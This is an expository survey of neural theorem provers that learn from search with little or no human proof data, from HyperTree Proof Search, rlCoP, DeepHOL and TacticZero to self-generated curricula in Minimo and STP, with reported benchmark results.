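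A prover that attempts a theorem far beyond its ability fails and learns little. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* that such a prover has no obvious way to produce easier statements that lead up to the hard one. They instead gave their prover statements of varied difficulty, and through expert iteration it solved progressively harder problems without human proofs of them. Some later provers write their own statements to prove.

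The number of possible actions is another difference. AlphaZero's chess network gives probabilities to 4,672 encoded moves, and the program sets the illegal ones to zero. Tactics can't be listed this way, because they can take any library theorem or mathematical expression as an argument. To prove that some whole number x satisfies x² = 1369, for example, a prover may have to supply the number 37, which doesn't appear in the goal. The usual solution is to have a language model write tactics as text and let the proof assistant reject those that don't work.

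This weakens the search, because the selection formula can only choose among tactics that the model has already written. If none of them is right, more simulations won't help. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks the model for new tactics as the search returns to a goal, allowing up to C·N^α requests after N visits, where C and α are constants. If C were 2 and α were 0.5, the search could make 20 requests by the hundredth visit.

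Writing tactics as text also makes it much harder to start from scratch. The agent with four actions can begin by choosing at random and will sometimes prove something. A randomly initialised language model writes nonsense, and Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, 2022) expected that it would never produce a valid tactic. They therefore trained theirs on existing proofs before it began to search. A developer who wants to avoid human proofs can restrict the prover to a fixed list of actions, but the list then largely determines what the prover can do.

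Rewards are also rarer than in games. A weak move in chess may not lose the game, and exploring what follows can still be informative. A bad tactic can leave an unprovable goal, as replacing 3 with x did in the Lean example of 2 + 3 = 5, and the search may use much of its budget there without finding out. One remedy is to estimate how much of the proof remains. Wang and colleagues give each tactic a reward of −1, so a value of −3 means that about three more steps should finish the proof. This lets the search prefer a nearly complete proof to one that has barely started. Their design draws on AlphaProof, which also estimates the remaining work.

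The last difference is that one tactic can split a goal into several subgoals, which changes the shape of the tree. Suppose a prover knows that n ≤ m and wants to show that n + k ≤ m + k. Induction on k produces two subgoals, the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1. The prover can choose any tactic that works on the original goal, but if it chooses induction, it must prove both subgoals. The tree therefore alternates between OR nodes, where one successful tactic is enough, and AND nodes, where every subgoal needs a proof.

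We can treat proving a theorem as a game in which the prover picks a tactic and an imaginary opponent picks the subgoal it must prove next. But AlphaZero's search concentrates on the opponent's most likely replies. Lample and colleagues warn that this search can overlook a subgoal that looks easy but is impossible to prove. A tactic is useless if any of its subgoals can't be proved.

### HyperTree Proof Search

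HyperTree Proof Search follows all the subgoals of a tactic at once. The name comes from hypergraphs, in which one edge can lead to several nodes, just as one tactic can lead to several subgoals. Like AlphaZero, the search repeats three phases: selection, expansion and back-propagation.

In the selection phase, the search starts at the theorem g and chooses a tactic using a formula much like AlphaZero's. Suppose the tactic produces two subgoals, g₀ and g₁. HyperTree Proof Search chooses the best-scoring tactic for each and follows both, whereas an ordinary tree search would follow only one. If the tactic for g₀ leads to g₂ and g₃, and the tactic for g₁ leads to g₄, the result is an incomplete proof with three unproved subgoals. Proving all three would prove the theorem.

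In expansion, the language model suggests tactics for g₂, g₃ and g₄. The proof assistant tests them, and the search adds the valid ones to the tree along with any new subgoals. In this example, a tactic for g₂ leaves nothing to prove, so g₂ is solved. If every suggestion for a goal fails, the search marks the goal as invalid and removes any tactic that leads to it.

In back-propagation, a solved goal gets the value 1 and an invalid goal 0. For the rest, a part of the model called the critic estimates the chance of a proof, which plays the role of AlphaZero's value. Suppose the critic gives 0.1 for g₃ and 0.5 for g₄. The value of a goal is the product of the values of the subgoals that the chosen tactic leads to:

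```
g₀ = g₂ × g₃ = 1 × 0.1 = 0.1
g₁ = g₄ = 0.5
g  = g₀ × g₁ = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05
```

The search adds 0.05 to the total for the tactic it chose at g and increases that tactic's visit count by one. If the search had chosen this tactic three times before, with values totaling 0.55, its average Q falls from 0.18 to 0.15. The difficulty of g₃ therefore lowers Q for the tactic chosen at g, two levels up, even though g₂ is solved and g₄ looks promising.

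Multiplying the values assumes that the subgoals are independent, which Lample and colleagues say they assume for simplicity. But if two subgoals each have a 0.5 chance of being proved because both need the same difficult lemma, the chance of proving both is close to 0.5, not the 0.25 that multiplying gives. The product also penalises tactics that create many easy subgoals, since ten subgoals with a 0.9 chance each have a combined value of about 0.35.

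Wang and colleagues value a tactic by its hardest subgoal rather than by the sum of its subgoals. If one subgoal needs about four more steps and another about nine, the value is −9, not −13. This underestimates the total work but avoids penalizing a tactic for producing many subgoals. Their search also tends to visit the harder subgoal first, which should reveal a hopeless tactic sooner.

Some subgoals can't be solved separately because they share an unknown. Suppose a prover must find a number x with x > 3 and x² < 20, and postpones choosing x. Choosing 4 satisfies both conditions, but a prover working on the first alone might choose 10, which makes the second impossible. Both systems check for shared unknowns and keep those subgoals together.

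AlphaZero's training method carried over less well than its search. Lample and colleagues tried a version of it, training the policy on the tactics that the search favoured at frequently visited goals. Its success rate on Metamath theorems was 51.6%, compared with 68.6% when they trained only on the shortest proof found for each theorem. This is probably because visit counts in a failed search mostly record where the search got stuck, while every step of a finished proof is known to work.

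Without the critic, success on held-out Metamath theorems fell from 57.4% to 52.2%. The critic helped more when it learned graded estimates from the search than when it learned to treat every unsolved goal as hopeless. The researchers also sent the updated model to the searching programs every five minutes, rather than after a long round of search, and less frequent updates gave worse results.

### Results, and what people supplied

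Lample and colleagues tested their system, Evariste, in three environments. In Metamath it proved 72.4% of test theorems within 32 attempts each. The same model without the search-based training reached 61.2%, and GPT-f, an earlier prover from OpenAI, had reached 56.2%. The paper's headline figure of 82.6% is the share of a different set of theorems that Evariste proved at least once during training. Evariste had trained on the statements of those theorems, but not on their proofs.

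Evariste's Lean benchmark was miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems. It solved 41.0% of the test problems within 64 attempts, compared with 35.3% before search-based training and 36.6% for GPT-f. The third environment, Equations, was built for this work and covered only identities and inequalities. Evariste proved 91.3% of 160 identities, one of them in 117 steps, while a model without search-based training never passed 36%.

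The three environments differed in what people had supplied:

| Human input | Metamath | Lean | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, as simple rewriting rules |
| Library and tactics | Metamath's main collection | Mathlib and Lean's tactics | No library, only basic rules |
| Problem statements | Theorems from the collection | Mathlib theorems and competition problems | 160 identities |
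| Proofs | About 35,000 theorems with proofs | About 24,000 theorems with proofs | None; a program generated them |
| General text | Mathematics papers | Mathematics papers | Mathematics papers |

The mathematics papers used for pretraining came to about six billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Lample and colleagues found that pretraining on these papers alone worked better than adding code, online mathematics questions and general web pages. This is relevant to limiting a prover's knowledge of the world, although mathematics papers still contain ordinary prose.

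Equations comes closest to AlphaZero, and search-based training made the greatest difference there. But it's a narrow environment, and the 91.3% is for identities the system practised on. Practice added about 11 percentage points in Metamath and about 6 in Lean, to a model that had already learned from human proofs. This is good evidence that the method can improve on imitating human proofs, but very little evidence that it can replace imitation. The researchers expected that searching for proofs of the available statements would not produce enough training data in the long run, and that provers would need to generate new theorems, much as self-play generates new games.

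The same general method has since produced much better results with more human material. In 2026 Wang and colleagues reported that a fairly small model (1.7 billion parameters) solved 79.9% of the miniF2F test problems within 32 attempts. But it started as a general language model, trained on Lean code and informal mathematics, and learned tactics from existing proofs before it practised on about 25,000 competition problems. Because it had all five human inputs, its improvement over Evariste is little evidence of what search alone can do.

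Tree search may not be necessary for a model with that much preparation. Wang and colleagues list two systems that write a whole proof at once and score higher on the same problems within 32 attempts: Goedel-Prover-V2-8B at 84.6% and Pythagoras-Prover-4B at 86.1%. A developer who rules out human text and proofs can't skip search this way, because a randomly initialised network has not learned to write even one valid tactic.

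## How strong are provers that learn from search without human proofs?

Between 2018 and 2021, four research teams built provers that choose only among moves people have defined, so the provers didn't have to write tactics from scratch. Each team gave its prover theorems to attempt, without their proofs, and no general text. Most developers have since switched to pretrained language models, but these systems still provide some of the best evidence of how far a prover can get by learning only from its own attempts.

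### rlCoP: steering a very simple prover

Kaliszyk and colleagues built rlCoP on top of leanCoP, a prover whose core takes seven lines of code. leanCoP works in first-order logic, which can express claims about all objects or at least one object. It proves a theorem by assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction. Each step connects the current goal to a clause that conflicts with it, which either closes the goal or leaves new ones.

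Choosing the wrong clauses can make such a prover run forever. Suppose it has three clauses: 0 has property P; if x has P, then x + 1 has P; and 0 doesn't have P. The first and last contradict each other, so a single step can finish the proof. But a prover that keeps choosing the middle clause will derive that 1 has P, then 2, then 3, and so on.

leanCoP avoids the trap by trying all short proofs before any longer ones, which takes a long time if even the shortest proof has many steps. Kaliszyk and colleagues removed this safeguard, leaving a bare prover that picks steps at random. They then added a tree search much like AlphaZero's, which runs 2,000 simulations before it commits to a step. After each round of proving, the system updated its policy and value using its own attempts.

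The policy and value were decision trees, fitted with the standard program XGBoost to hand-designed features, such as the number of open goals and the short sequences of symbols in them. The team briefly tried neural networks, but they were not much better, and XGBoost was faster.

The problems came from the library of Mizar, another proof assistant. There were 32,524 of them, and conventional automated provers had already solved them all, given many strategies and plenty of time. rlCoP practised on 29,272 problems for ten rounds, and the team held back the other 3,252 for testing. Every prover had a limit of 200,000 inferences per problem:

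| Prover | Unseen problems proved, of 3,252 |
|---|---|
| Bare prover, random steps | 431 |
| Tree search without learning | 804 |
| leanCoP, rewritten in the language OCaml | 1,143 |
| rlCoP, best round | 1,624 |

rlCoP proved 42% more problems than leanCoP. This is the best of ten test results, but the last round gave almost the same number, 1,621. Counting inferences favours rlCoP, because it takes about four times as long over each one. But leanCoP proved only 43% of the whole collection even with 4 million inferences per problem, while rlCoP proved 50% of the problems it had never seen. So rlCoP would probably have won on equal time too.

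On a smaller set of 2,003 problems, the team tested the two learned parts separately and found that the policy, which suggests the next step to try, was more useful than the value, which judges how promising a position is. Learning only the policy gave 1,087 proofs at best and learning only the value gave 856, compared with 1,235 for both together.

Later versions changed the learning method but kept the loop. *Prolog Technology Reinforcement Learning Prover* (2020) describes plCoP, which improved significantly when its policy trained only on successful attempts. Lample and colleagues later found a similar effect in HyperTree Proof Search. *Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning* (2019) replaced the hand-designed features with a graph neural network, which represents a formula as a graph of connected symbols. *The Role of Entropy in Guiding a Connection Prover* (2021) added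 this network to plCoP.

### DeepHOL: finding the right theorem among ten thousand

rlCoP never had to find relevant theorems in a large library, which is often the hardest part of a proof. DeepHOL did. *HOList* (2019) introduced this prover along with a training environment for the proof assistant HOL Light. The original DeepHOL first imitated human proofs and then improved through reinforcement learning. *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* tests what happens without the human proofs.

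DeepHOL uses a graph neural network to score tactics and premises (earlier theorems that a tactic can take as arguments). It chooses from about 10,000 premises at each step. An untrained network picks mostly irrelevant ones, so it proves very few theorems and has almost nothing to learn from. The first version trained without human proofs had this problem and proved only 7.0% of the held-out theorems.

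The researchers started the prover off with tf-idf, a statistic from text search. The goal is the search query, and the library's theorems are the documents. Each symbol has the weight log(N/n), where N is the number of theorems and n is the number that contain the symbol. In a library of 10,000 theorems, a symbol that occurs in ten has a weight of 6.9, and one that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.7. Theorems that share a rare concept with the goal, such as an orthogonal matrix, therefore rank highly, while theorems that share only an equals sign do not.

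DeepHOL gives each tactic a mixed list of premises, some chosen by the network and some by the statistic. This works only because a few useless premises rarely make a tactic fail. In a test that added random premises to steps from human proofs, MESON, one of the main tactics, still succeeded 87% of the time with eight extra premises, but only 6% with 32.

When DeepHOL finds a proof, it tests the premises in each step, including those suggested by the statistic, by rerunning the step in the proof assistant with one premise removed at a time. If the result doesn't change, it discards that premise. The network trains on the remaining premises and learns to rank the discarded ones lower.

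DeepHOL practised on 10,214 theorem statements from areas such as topology and calculus. The researchers compared several versions on 3,225 other theorems:

| What the prover learned from | Held-out theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Human proofs only | 49.95% |
| Its own proofs, without tf-idf | 7.0% |
| Its own proofs, with tf-idf | 56.3% |
| Human proofs and its own, with tf-idf | 59.9% |

The version trained without human proofs beat pure imitation and came within four percentage points of the version trained on both human proofs and its own. Human proofs evidently added little once the prover could generate enough of its own. Most of the remaining failures must have had other causes, such as the network's design or the simple breadth-first search, since human proofs didn't fix them either.

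The network also learned much more about choosing premises than tf-idf could supply. When tf-idf chose all the premises and the network learned only to choose tactics, the system proved 43% of the held-out theorems at some point in training, compared with 64% for the full method. Another version used tf-idf only at the start, to find a batch of easy proofs, and then relied on its network. It kept improving but didn't reach the level of the full method.

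Human proofs influenced the design in one small way. A full training run took five days on 2,000 CPUs and eight GPUs, which was too much computation to repeat for every version of tf-idf, so the researchers chose the version that best recovered the premises in a sample of human proofs. Even this version ranked only 15% of those premises among its top 16, so a weak signal of relevance was enough to start the learning.

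### TacticZero: learning when to go back

DeepHOL learned which steps to take but searched in a fixed order. *TacticZero*, a prover for HOL4, also learned when to abandon a proof attempt and return to an earlier one. It does this by keeping a list of fringes, which are sets of goals that would establish the theorem if all of them were proved. Every successful tactic adds a new fringe without deleting the old ones.

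For example, suppose the theorem is that "p and q" implies "p and q". A tactic splits it into goal A, that p and q imply p, and goal B, that p and q imply q. The agent then makes a poor choice and uses induction on A, which splits it into one case where p is true and another where p is false:

| Fringe | Goals left to prove | How the agent got there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The theorem | Start |
| 1 | A, B | Split the theorem in fringe 0 |
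| 2 | A with p true, A with p false, B | Used induction on A in fringe 1 |
| 3 | B | Went back to fringe 1 and simplified A |
| 4 | None | Simplified B in fringe 3 |

An empty fringe means the proof is complete. The network estimates how easy each goal is, adds up the estimates within each fringe, and is more likely to choose a fringe with a higher total. It then picks a tactic for the first goal in that fringe, followed by the tactic's arguments. The agent receives a reward of 5 for a proof, or 15 if it usually fails on that theorem, and loses 5 if it runs out of steps. It also gets tiny rewards for closing goals. When the agent fails on a theorem it has proved before, the system takes it step by step through one of its earlier proofs.

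In a small experiment, TacticZero trained for two weeks on a single GPU, using 80% of a set of 1,342 theorems from HOL4's core library. It then proved 132 of the other 268 theorems, with ten seconds for each. Three hammers together, with help in selecting premises, proved 112. Hammers are tools that translate a goal into the language of a conventional automated prover and then try to rebuild the resulting proof in the proof assistant. TacticZero proved 71 theorems that the hammers missed and missed 51 that they proved.

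When the researchers kept TacticZero's learned tactics but replaced its backtracking, which lets it choose where to resume, with a fixed search order, the best version proved 116 theorems, 16 fewer than the full system. Without this ability, TacticZero loses nearly all of its lead over the hammers.

TacticZero's results cover only theorems that the team knew its nine tactics could prove, so the 132 proofs don't mean that it could prove half of HOL4's library. Gauthier, Kaliszyk and Urban (2018), in *TacticToe*, used a much broader set to test a HOL4 prover that learns from human proofs, and it proved 39% of 7,902 theorems in five seconds each. We can't tell from these two figures which prover was better.

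TacticZero's main weakness is that it can't write new mathematical expressions. It can use only the names of earlier theorems and the variables in the goal as arguments, so it couldn't supply the 37 needed to solve x² = 1369. The paper lists generating such terms freely as future work.

### Hindsight replay: learning from failed searches

rlCoP, DeepHOL and TacticZero all stall if they find no proofs early on, or if there is a large gap in difficulty between the easy theorems and the rest. A DeepMind team, Aygün, Orseau and colleagues (2021), in *Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay*, dealt with this by making failed searches useful.

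The prover built by Aygün and colleagues repeatedly picks a clause and combines it with the clauses it has already processed, until it derives a contradiction. Most of the strongest conventional provers work this way, and the researchers suspect that rlCoP fell short of them because it kept leanCoP's goal-by-goal style. Their prover learns which clause to pick next.

Suppose the prover starts with these facts, among many others:

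- If X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z.
- Alice is a parent of Bob.
- Bob is a parent of Charlie.

The prover runs out of time while trying to prove a much harder theorem. By then it has derived that Alice is a grandparent of any child of Bob, that Bob is a grandparent of any child of Charlie, and that Alice is a grandparent of Charlie. Ordinary training would discard this search. Hindsight replay relabels it as a successful proof of something it did derive, such as the fact that Alice is Charlie's grandparent. The clause about Bob's children becomes a positive example because it led to that fact, and the clause about Charlie's children becomes a negative example because it didn't.

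The network takes the relabelled goal as input along with the clause it has to score, so it learns which clauses lead towards which goals. Any derived clause can serve as a goal, so a single failed search with thousands of clauses contains millions of possible training examples. The system samples from these and favours short goals, because the contradiction it has to derive is the empty clause.

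Aygün and colleagues tested this on 1,116 conjectures from TPTP, a standard collection of problems for automated provers. They used 20 domains, each with its own axioms, and left out every problem that involves equality. For each domain they trained ten small networks from scratch for a week, with 1,000 search programs running in parallel. Their main comparison was with E, a leading conventional prover that had been in development for almost two decades and came with 450 strategies tuned on an earlier version of TPTP:

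| Prover | Conjectures proved, of 1,116 |
|---|---|
| Simple search without learning | 490 |
| Learning from successful proofs only | 753 |
| Learning with hindsight replay | 949 |
| E, first hour | 935 |
| E, seven days | 972 |

Hindsight replay helped most where the simple search found very few proofs to learn from. In two domains about the algebra of fields, with 278 conjectures in total, the simple search proved 15, and learning from successful proofs raised this only to 20. Hindsight replay raised it to 152, compared with 172 for E after seven days. Over a larger set of conjectures, the learned prover found a shorter proof than E for 921 of the 941 that both proved.

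A weakness of the comparison is that the prover practised on the same conjectures that were used to score it. The researchers argue that a separate test set is unnecessary because the system sees only proofs it found itself, so it can't score well by memorising. This is a fair way to measure how many given conjectures a system can settle, but unlike rlCoP's test, it doesn't show how well the trained network would do on a new theorem.

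Network size was a problem too. The team's networks could read at most 128 symbols and other nodes of the formulas at a time, and ignored the rest. A larger network might choose clauses better, but it would examine fewer in the same time. E already generated clauses about 25 times as fast as the team's prover, since it doesn't run a network on each one.

### What people supplied

None of the four provers learned from human proofs or general text, but they received quite different amounts of the other inputs:

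| Human input | rlCoP | DeepHOL without human proofs | TacticZero | DeepMind's prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Library and tactics | Axioms with each problem; no tactics | HOL Light's tactics and about 10,000 theorems per step | Nine HOL4 tactics and earlier theorems | Axioms of each domain; no tactics |
| Problem statements | 29,272 | 10,214 | About 1,070 | 1,116 |
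| Proofs | No | Only to choose the version of tf-idf | No | No |
| General text | No | No | No | No |

TacticZero also pretrained part of its network on 4,360 definitions and theorems from HOL4's library to learn to represent formulas. Humans wrote this material, but it contains only formal statements.

### Has anybody scaled this up?

Since 2021, the clearest progress has come from conventional provers with a small learned component. In *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, Suda (2025) trained a network to choose clauses for Vampire, one of the strongest provers for first-order logic. With about ten seconds per problem, Vampire guided by the network proved 20% more unseen TPTP problems than its default strategy did. It also proved more than 100 problems from TPTP's hardest category, roughly half of which had no recorded proof by any system.

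Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, applied the method to problems from three proof assistants. They trained a network for each and tested it on 5,000 unseen problems:

| Source of problems | Default Vampire | Vampire with trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Mizar | 1,543 | 3,101 |
| Isabelle | 2,178 | 2,715 |
| Coq | 399 | 772 |

These networks have only about 250,000 parameters each. They seem to learn something quite narrow, because a network trained on problems from one source usually made Vampire perform worse than its default on problems from the others. Chvalovský and colleagues suspect that the networks mostly learn to handle the way each source encodes its problems, and learn less about proving in general. One network trained on all the sources for 17 days nearly matched the specialised ones.

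The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Serious users of Vampire run many strategies in turn, so the team compared large collections of strategies with and without learned guidance. Adding the guided strategies raised the number of problems solved within about ten seconds by 12.2%, but the overall number by only 4.1%. The older comparison of rlCoP with leanCoP used a single weak strategy, which leaves much more room for improvement.

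This work still relied on some human help. The network starts out random and would guide the search badly, so it first learns from Vampire's hand-designed heuristic. Each Mizar conjecture also came with only the earlier theorems used in its human proof, so the prover didn't have to search for premises, which DeepHOL had to learn to do. Still, learned guidance made a deliberately weakened version of Vampire outperform the default version, so learning can replace at least some human engineering.

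Nobody seems to have scaled up learning from search without human proofs in Lean. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small open prover that follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaProof. Kripner and Straka call it trained from scratch because they didn't start from an existing pretrained model. But they first trained it on 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code, then on 258,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, before it practised on about 97,000 machine-translated statements. They considered the early phases necessary because writing valid and varied tactics is hard in itself. NanoProof solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power.

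It's therefore hard to say how strong a prover without human proofs could become with modern resources. DeepHOL's 25 CPU-years made it a large experiment for 2019, but its network was small and its search crude. More computing power alone might not have helped much, because rlCoP was already running out of new proofs to learn from. Lample and colleagues expected this of provers trained on a fixed set of statements. rlCoP proved 12,325 of its 29,272 training problems after one round and 14,403 after five, but only 14,487 after ten. Hindsight replay creates extra training goals from the same statements, but only those that a search happens to derive.

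## Can a prover set its own training problems?

Like rlCoP, provers built on language models run out of new proofs to learn from if people give them a fixed set of problems. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained one until it had proved about 11.4% of a large collection of statements, then sampled 2.5 million attempts at the rest. Only 131 were correct, far too few to learn much from. They add that a model is unlikely to learn university-level techniques by practising only on school-level problems.

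A prover that wrote its own problems might avoid both limits, and people would no longer have to supply problem statements, one of the five human inputs. True statements are easy to produce, because a program can apply the rules of a logic at random. But most of these statements are useless for practice. Many are trivial, like 0 = 0, and others just add irrelevant assumptions to a trivial fact. A developer can reward the conjecturer for difficulty, but a hard statement may still be pointless. Proving that 4,817 × 9,236 = 44,489,812 from the axioms of arithmetic takes a huge number of steps, and a conjecturer could go on to larger and larger numbers without the prover learning a new idea.

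AlphaZero didn't have to choose its own training problems, because chess has a fixed starting position. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* that no rule of mathematics determines which statement to work on next. Mathematicians learn to choose well, and a system that practises alone needs a substitute for their judgement.

### An adversary that builds theorems

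*Adversarial Learning to Reason in an Arbitrary Logic* (Purgał and Kaliszyk, 2022) trains a prover against an adversary that builds statements for it to prove. The adversary wins if the prover fails, so it learns to build statements that the prover can't yet prove. The only human input is the inference rules of a logic.

The adversary must not be able to win by proposing a false statement, so it starts with an unspecified statement, X, and applies the rules backwards, as if proving X. Each rule may fill in more of X. When the adversary has nothing left to prove, it has both a theorem and a proof of it. A player who tries a rule that doesn't fit loses immediately.

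Here is one of their examples. "A, B ⊢ C" means that C follows from A and B, and ⊥ stands for a statement that is always false.

| Move | Rule, used backwards | Still to prove | Statement so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | X | X |
| 1 | To prove A → C, assume A and prove C | A, B ⊢ C | B ⊢ A → C |
| 2 | To prove D ∧ E, prove D and prove E | A, B ⊢ D; A, B ⊢ E | B ⊢ A → (D ∧ E) |
| 3 | To prove D, prove D ∧ F | A, B ⊢ D ∧ F; A, B ⊢ E | Unchanged |
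| 4 | An assumption needs no proof | D ∧ F, B ⊢ E | B ⊢ (D ∧ F) → (D ∧ E) |
| 5 | To prove anything, prove ⊥ | D ∧ F, B ⊢ ⊥ | Unchanged |
| 6 | To prove ⊥, prove G ∧ ⊥ | D ∧ F, B ⊢ G ∧ ⊥ | Unchanged |
| 7 | An assumption needs no proof | Nothing | B ⊢ (D ∧ ⊥) → (D ∧ E) |

Move 4 closes a subgoal by letting A stand for D ∧ F, and move 7 lets F stand for ⊥. The finished theorem is trivially true, since D ∧ ⊥ can never hold and therefore implies anything. Before the prover's turn, the game replaces the remaining letters with fixed constants so that the prover can't choose convenient values for them. The prover needs only four moves here because it can derive the contradiction without first splitting D ∧ E.

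Purgał and Kaliszyk chose to build theorems backwards because some rules need several premises. For example, proving C by cases requires "A or B", "A implies C" and "B implies C". An adversary that worked forwards would have to derive three statements that fit together, which random play would almost never do, so training would soon teach it to avoid the rule. An adversary that works backwards can apply the rule at any time and then prove the three premises.

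Both players share one neural network, which trains much as AlphaZero's does, on 10,000 games per round. When the prover loses, the system adds the adversary's moves to the training data as a worked solution, so the prover can learn even if it loses every game.

Purgał and Kaliszyk compared this game with a network trained on a million random games, in which the adversary never learned. They tested both on human-written problems in nine logical systems and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that they encoded as a logic. The game did better in six of the ten settings, tied in one and did slightly worse in three. Its largest advantage was in S5, a logic of necessity and possibility, where it solved 24 problems and the network trained on random games solved 4. In one version of ordinary first-order logic, it solved 39 to the other network's 42. The game's figures are its best from any point in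 training, so they slightly overstate its performance.

The provers were weak in absolute terms. They could make only about a hundred moves, while conventional provers often find proofs with millions of inference steps. Progress stopped after a few rounds for most of the logics. Purgał and Kaliszyk leave open whether computing power on AlphaZero's scale would change this.

They also describe a way the game could break down completely. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work out the input from the output. The adversary could pick a number x, compute its hash y, and state that some number has the hash y. The adversary can prove this easily because it knows x, but the prover has practically no way to find a proof. An adversary that discovered such statements would win every game and have no incentive to try anything else, and the prover would gradually forget what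 it knew. They call these statements "Uninteresting Hard Theorems" and never saw the game get stuck on them, but a stronger adversary in a richer logic would be more likely to find them.

The opposite failure did happen when they switched to a style of proving in which the adversary has to fix its statement before it starts. The untrained prover won every game in the first round, so the system had nothing to learn from.

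### Minimo: starting from the axioms

Minimo, built by Poesia and colleagues, instead rewards its conjecturer for statements that are hard for the prover but still within its ability to prove, so a statement like the one about the hash earns no reward. A small language model with about 8.5 million parameters, trained from random weights, serves as both conjecturer and prover.

Minimo therefore restricts what the model can write. After each piece of a statement, a program works out which pieces could come next in a well-formed statement, and the model chooses only among those. After "1 + 1 =" in arithmetic, for example, the next piece must begin a number, so the model may choose zero, a successor, a sum or a product, but not another equals sign. Every finished statement is then meaningful, though not necessarily true. Fewer than 10% of attempts run past the limit of 150 pieces and fail. The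 proof environment, Peano, also offers a finite list of steps at each point in a proof, so the model never has to write a tactic.

Poesia and colleagues measure a theorem's difficulty by the probability that the current policy gives to its whole proof. If the policy gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the three steps of a proof, their product is 0.02 and its logarithm is −3.9. A one-step proof with a probability of 0.9 has a logarithm of −0.1. Lower numbers mean harder theorems, which tend to require longer searches. After each batch, Minimo labels the least likely 10% of proofs "hard", the most likely 50% "trivial" and the rest "easy". The model learns to write statements that match a given label, and in the next round Minimo prompts it for hard ones. Since the prover trains on the same proofs, it gives them higher probabilities afterwards, and the conjecturer then has to produce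 harder statements.

Minimo initially proves only 10–20% of its conjectures. It compensates with hindsight replay, which also gives the conjecturer hundreds of true statements to learn from. Without these, the conjecturer went back to generating trivial statements, often 0 = 0 with unnecessary assumptions.

Poesia and colleagues trained Minimo separately on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, for five rounds of 200 conjectures each, which took 8 to 16 hours on one GPU. In group theory, Minimo's proofs of its own conjectures grew from an average of 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest grew from 4 to 9. The longest proof grew from 5 to 11 steps in propositional logic and from 4 to 7 in arithmetic.

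They then tested it on theorems that people had chosen: about 30 from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to use Lean. They picked only problems that a prover can reasonably solve directly from the axioms. Minimo solved more of them as it trained, although it was never given them in training. Only the final version proved four of Kleene's theorems, including that "if and only if" is symmetric and transitive. It was also the only version to prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which needs induction on m, not on n. The main part of its proof took 12 steps, compared with 7 in a person's proof.

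This is a tiny experiment, but it does show that a system can improve on human problems by practising only on its own. The practice problems are less encouraging. Early in training, the group theory conjectures included e = e, where e is the identity, the element that changes nothing when you multiply by it. By the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was:

```
for every g, if e = (g⁻¹)² then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))
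```

The assumption lets us replace (g⁻¹)² with e, and then both sides are e multiplied by itself. The proof takes nine steps but needs no insight. Poesia and colleagues say that Minimo most often finds harder conjectures by making statements longer and more complicated. They attribute this to its fixed library, which can't store proved results as lemmas, so Minimo has to start every proof from the axioms.

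People also gave Minimo slightly more help than the axioms alone. They marked many of the axioms for use either forwards, to derive new facts, or backwards, to break up a goal. The induction axiom, for example, is marked for backward use. These marks are much less informative than a set of tactics, but they contain some knowledge of how to prove things.

### STP: a pretrained model in both roles

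The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) works in Lean, where a model starting from scratch would make no progress. Dong and Ma therefore started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a language model already trained on formal proofs. In a second experiment, with the proof assistant Isabelle, they used Llemma, a language model specialised in mathematics. Both language models were built from models trained on large amounts of internet text.

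The conjecturer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement. For example, it generalised the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1 to 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n of at least 1. This is harder, but similar methods can prove it. In an odder case, the conjecturer started from the fact that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1 and proposed that the division leaves a remainder of at most 1, although the remainder is always 0. Dong and Ma remark that people would be unlikely to put this in a collection of problems.

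The prover then makes 32 attempts at each conjecture. Dong and Ma select the conjectures that will train the conjecturer in four steps:

- They keep a conjecture only if the prover succeeds at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts, which means between 1 and 8 successes out of 32.
- They require the proof to use the lemma that the conjecturer received.
- They divide the length of the shortest proof by the length of the statement, and discard the fifth of the conjectures with the lowest scores. A statement of 200 characters with a proof of 40 scores 0.2, and one of 50 characters with a proof of 100 scores 2. This removes many statements that are long but shallow.
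- They adjust the weights of the remaining conjectures so that their mix of subjects resembles that of the human problems the prover hasn't solved yet. If many of the unsolved problems are about number theory but few of the conjectures are, the number theory conjectures count for more.

The last two steps are meant to prevent drift. Dong and Ma say they had to design the reward carefully because they trained for about 50 rounds, compared with Minimo's five. Without the last step, the conjecturer could learn to produce a single type of statement that reliably has the right difficulty. But that step needs a large collection of human problems to imitate, so STP's curriculum is only partly self-generated. Dong and Ma used LeanWorkbook, which contains about 89,000 statements machine-translated from ordinary mathematical language.

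In the Lean experiment, STP generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs over 48 rounds. It proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier system, which used expert iteration without a conjecturer. The earlier system used a different model, but Dong and Ma also continued training their own model by expert iteration, with the same number of attempts per round, and it improved much more slowly than STP. Even a perfect prover could not reach 100%, because the translation produced many statements that cannot be proved. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved statements by hand and found only 7 provable, which suggests that a perfect prover would reach between 39% and 69%.

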